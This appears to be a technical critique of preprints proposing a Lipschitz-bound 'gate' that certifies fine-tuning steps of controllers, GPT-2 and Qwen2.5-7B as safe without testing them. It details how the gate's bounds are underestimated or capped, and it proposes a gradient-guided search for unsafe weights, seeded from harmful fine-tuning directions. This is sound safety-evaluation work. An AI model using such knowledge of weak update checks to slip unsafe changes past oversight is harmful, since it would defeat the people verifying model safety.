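A system with one weight shows the difference. Let dx/dt = θx with x = 1 at the start, so x is e<sup>10θ</sup> after ten seconds. Suppose the requirement is that changing θ from θ₀ = 0 raises this final value by at most 1. The sensitivity equation gives a slope of 10 at θ₀, so the formula m/L gives a safe radius of 0.1. But at θ = 0.1, the final value is 1.72 higher, and the slope is 27.

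On a ball of radius 0.01, the constant is only 11% larger than the slope at the centre. Scrivens' analytical balls are also small, so the error may be modest. Guaranteeing that would require bounding how fast S changes with the weights, or solving the sensitivity equation with intervals that cover the whole ball. The preprint does neither, so the sensitivity equation alone does not make the guarantee unconditional.

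How to read the table also depends on which norm the equation uses, and the preprint's one-line derivation doesn't specify it. If Scrivens took the operator norm of S at the starting weights, the analytical constant is a slope that the controller actually has, so the true constant would be at least 6,533 for the largest controller and the estimate would be at least 769 times too low. If Scrivens instead added up the lengths of the columns of S, the sum could exceed the operator norm by a factor of 132 even for a single output.

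A second formula uses Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast two solutions of a differential equation can separate. It gives a much larger constant, 3,227 for a 240-weight controller. As printed, it states

$$\|\Delta u\| \le \|W_{\text{out}}\|\,e^{\|W_{\text{rec}}\|T}\,T\,\|\Delta\theta\|,$$

where u is the control signal, W_out holds the output weights, W_rec holds the recurrent weights and T is the duration. This can't hold in general. If all the output weights are zero, the right-hand side is zero, but changing those weights changes the control signal. The formula also bounds the signal and not the robot's path, so a further step would have to account for the physics.

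The four feedforward controllers all have the same analytical constant, 45.7, although they range from 130 to 4,610 weights. Networks with different weights would normally get different bounds, so this raises another doubt about the results. Two of the estimated constants, 60.0 and 63.7, are larger than 45.7, but they include a multiplier of 2.5. Without it they are about 24 and 25, so the observed slopes probably don't refute the bound.

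### Unsafe changes that the gate accepted

The run that accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks was one of five in which Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, had to avoid obstacles. Each run passed through ten balls, and 40 changes were proposed in each ball along an estimated performance gradient.

Scrivens reports no false acceptances in the other four runs, but also reports a mean of 1.4 per run with a standard deviation of 2.6. Six false acceptances over five runs would give a mean of 1.2. A mean of 1.4 requires seven, and the standard deviation fits six in one run and one in another, so a second run probably accepted an unsafe change too.

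This controller has 496 weights, well within the range for which Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional. But ball chaining samples a new constant at every centre, and these runs did not use the analytical bounds. In the run the preprint shows in detail, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm improved, which suggests that better performance brought the arm closer to the obstacles. A margin of 0.001 leaves little room for error in L.

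Following a performance gradient is a harder test than making random changes, but it doesn't seek out unsafe changes. In another experiment, Scrivens moved a 240-weight controller along such a gradient to 95% of the ball's radius, and all 200 accepted changes were safe. Scrivens estimated the gradient from ten finite differences. If their directions were random, the estimate captured only about a fifth of the true gradient's length, so most of each step went in directions unrelated to performance or safety.

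### GPT-2 and a radius set by a cap

In the GPT-2 experiment, reported in a companion theory preprint, Scrivens added small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters, to the attention layers and trained their 147,456 weights for 30 steps on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 16.3. Scrivens defined a model as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice that value, which leaves a margin of 16.31. This definition measures prediction quality and has no direct connection to harmful behaviour.

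With 100 random probes and a multiplier of 5, the estimated constant was 0.168. The preprint gives the radius as m/L = 2.53, but

$$\frac{16.31}{0.168} \approx 97.$$

The value 2.53 comes from a cap at half the length of the weight vector, which Scrivens mentions in the same sentence. Without the cap, the ball would extend to 19 times the length of the weight vector. Any constant below 6.4 would give the same capped radius, so the result doesn't depend on whether 0.168 is right.

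Random checks outside the ball show how much the cap matters. Of 100 changes checked, 8 violated the requirement, all at more than 1.5 times the capped radius. The uncapped gate would have accepted those eight unless they were more than 38 times the capped radius from the centre. Scrivens takes the result as confirmation that the ball's boundary is meaningful, but the cap placed the boundary there.

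Perplexity would have to rise by an average of 6.4 per unit of distance to use up the margin within a distance of 2.53. That rate is 38 times the estimated constant and 192 times the largest slope observed. For a linear function with this many weights, the steepest of 100 random slopes is typically 1/140 of the gradient norm. If perplexity behaved like such a function, the true constant would be near 4.8, or 28 times the estimate. The capped ball would still be safe, because 4.8 is below 6.4.

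But perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so if the loss rises linearly in some direction, perplexity rises exponentially. The table shows the distance along the steepest direction at which perplexity would double, depending on whether perplexity or the loss is linear. The second column uses the typical ratio between the gradient norm and the largest observed slope, and the third uses the ratio that covers 95% of cases.

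| Linear quantity | Typical case | 95% case |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Prediction loss | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Two of the distances are longer than the radius of 2.53 and two are shorter, so whether the ball contains unsafe weights depends on which plausible assumption is made.

Curvature could matter even more, because training has already reduced the gradient. Among 50 random changes inside the ball, the largest rise in perplexity was about 0.05, or 0.003 in loss. Doubling the perplexity takes a rise in loss of 0.69. If the loss grows with the square of the distance and the largest rise occurred near the edge of the ball, a change along a direction with about 230 times the typical curvature would double the perplexity inside the ball. With 147,456 weights and no negative curvature, one direction can have up to 147,456 times the average curvature.

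All 50 changes were safe. By the rule for samples without a failure, that limits the unsafe share of the sampled changes to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The smallest remaining margin was 16.26 out of 16.31. At the edge of the ball, L allows a rise of 0.168 × 2.53 = 0.43, and the largest observed rise was about 12% of that. Scrivens concludes that the Lipschitz bound is tight within the ball, but a tight bound would mean that some change comes close to the maximum. Random changes barely affected perplexity in these checks, which is also why random probes gave such a small constant.

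Scrivens' theory preprint also gives a closed-form constant for each layer of a transformer, but describes computing a usable bound for the whole model as an open problem. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the constants of all the later layers, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged. The published values omit this product. For GPT-2, the value of 142.5 comes from the single-layer formula. Including the product would bring back the exponential growth with depth that makes other bounds for transformers useless.

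### Qwen2.5-7B and the steps that nobody tested

In the largest experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps by training adapters with 1,261,568 weights in its 28 layers, and estimated a constant for each layer. The constants sum to 90.59, so a margin of 1.0 gives a radius of 1/90.59 = 0.0110. The gate accepted 158 steps, or 79%. The other 42 left the current ball and triggered the safety test of ten adversarial prompts. All 42 passed, and each became the centre of a new ball.

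The preprint summarises this as 42 transitions that covered 234 times the radius of a single ball. That figure probably compares the distance moved by all layers together with a radius that applies to each layer separately. The total displacement was 2.583, or 0.061 per transition, which is more than five times the radius of 0.0110. If the gate lets each layer move by 0.0110, all 28 layers together can move √28 × 0.0110 = 0.058. The total displacement is about 44 times that distance, which is close to the number of transitions, as one would expect.

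Each layer has 45,056 adapter weights. If Scrivens estimated each layer's constant from 100 random directions, as for GPT-2, and the output were linear, the estimate would be about 1/16 of the true value, even after multiplying by 5. The radius under the layer-by-layer rule would then be about 16 times too large.

The preprint reports zero detected violations. For the accepted steps, that was certain in advance, because the gate saves time precisely by not testing them. A second run with 50 prompts makes this explicit. The gate accepted 151 steps, and Scrivens reports a saving of 7,550 prompt evaluations. Since

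$$151 \times 50 = 7{,}550,$$

the saving is the full safety test on every accepted step. In the first run, the 42 tests likewise match the 42 steps that left a ball. Neither run measured how many accepted steps were unsafe.

The tests just outside the balls give some indirect evidence about the accepted steps. In the first run, all of these tests passed, so a violation at an accepted step would have had to appear and disappear between two tests. In the run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 tested steps failed. Many of those failures were probably one training step away from weights the gate had accepted.

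That second run also ended with a model that Scrivens labels "not safe", because it passed only 98% of the prompts. This result is hard to reconcile with a working gate. If the system undid the rejected steps, the final weights were either a centre that had passed the test or a point that the gate had accepted inside a ball. The failure would then be a false acceptance, unless the test gives different results for the same weights. If the system kept the rejected steps, the gate didn't control which weights the model ended up with.

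Small changes to the weights can affect safety even if nobody intends them to. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or storing them at lower precision, raised the share of attack prompts that succeeded. Those changes were probably much larger than a step inside one of Scrivens' balls, so the result doesn't show that the accepted steps were unsafe, but it is a reason to test some of those steps.

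### A margin counted in prompts

Scrivens' margin of 1.0 for Qwen is the fraction of prompts that the model passed, not how far that fraction can fall before the model counts as unsafe. A pass rate of 0.98 counted as unsafe, so one failed prompt out of 50, a fall of 0.02, is a violation. With ten prompts, one failure is a fall of 0.1.

Even if 90.59 were a true Lipschitz constant of the pass rate, a radius of 1/90.59 would guarantee only that the rate stays above zero. Half the prompts could fail halfway to the edge of the ball. Keeping every prompt safe would require a radius of 0.0011 for ten prompts and 0.00022 for 50. A stricter test should give a smaller ball, yet the gate accepted nearly the same share of steps in both runs. Scrivens takes this as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety test.

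Correcting the margin would not fix a more basic problem, which is that the pass rate changes in jumps under greedy decoding and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The preprint doesn't specify which output its constants describe. If they describe a smooth output, such as the model's logits, dividing a fraction of prompts by them doesn't give a meaningful distance.

One could define a smooth margin by measuring, for each prompt, how much more probability the model assigns to a refusal than to a harmful answer, and require the smallest of these gaps to stay above a threshold. The Lipschitz constant would then have to refer to the same quantity.

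A gate can also work without a Lipschitz constant. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weight space in which every weight vector satisfies a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The largest such region is intractable to compute, so they restrict the search to simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own interval. Bound propagation gives a bound on the worst score anywhere in the box, and an optimiser enlarges the box while keeping that bound within the requirement. Any training method can then propose an update, and the gate moves the updated weights to the nearest point in the certified region.

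The box can be wide for weights that hardly matter, whereas a ball has the same radius in every direction. Scrivens found a similar benefit when changing only the time constants of a 240-weight controller, where the estimated safe radius was 37 times that of the full network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on image classification, hate-speech detection and multilingual adaptation. Their guarantee has a stated probability of failure because they estimate average performance from a finite sample of data, but it doesn't depend on having probed the steepest direction.

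### Searching for violations inside the ball

Scrivens calls the validity of the estimated constants falsifiable. A first test for GPT-2 could be to compute the gradient of the perplexity on the validation text at the centre of the ball. Apart from rounding, the gradient's length is a lower bound on the true constant, so the estimate of 0.168 is wrong if the length exceeds it. The linear model predicts a length of about 4.8.

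For Qwen, one could first run the 50 prompts on the 151 steps that the gate accepted. These 7,550 evaluations would take little more than three hours on the same hardware, since the whole second run took 3,787 seconds and included 2,450 of them. This would give the first measurement of the gate's false-acceptance rate on a language model.

Neither check looks for the worst weights in the ball. That takes a search guided by gradients:

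1. Fix the safety test, the centre and the radius before the search starts.
2. Choose a smooth quantity F that rises as the model approaches a violation. For GPT-2, this can be the prediction loss. For a controller, it can be the negative of the smallest distance to an obstacle. For Qwen, it can be the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a refusal.
3. Start at a random point in the ball and take a step of length η along the gradient of F. If the step leaves the ball, move back to the nearest point inside:

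$$\theta \leftarrow \text{Proj}\!\left(\theta+\eta\,\frac{\nabla F(\theta)}{\|\nabla F(\theta)\|}\right).$$

4. Repeat until F stops rising, then run the real safety test on the result and on several points along the way.
5. Restart from other points, and also from the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights.

Chen and colleagues found their worst-case directions with this kind of projected search. Harmful fine-tuning is a promising starting direction because it needs little data. They cite an experiment in which ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%.

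The search should also run in larger balls, to check that it can find violations. For GPT-2, random changes break the requirement somewhere beyond 1.5 times the radius, so a search that finds nothing at the same distances is too weak to be informative. Running random checks at each radius too would show how much smaller a radius the directed search needs to find a violation.

A single violation inside the original ball would prove the margin or the constant wrong. If the search finds none, the steepest slope it found is a better lower bound on L than the random probes gave, and dividing that slope by the original estimate gives the smallest multiplier that could have been enough. The small controllers are the best place to start, because the search can also show how much of the gap between 8.50 and 6,533 is underestimation.
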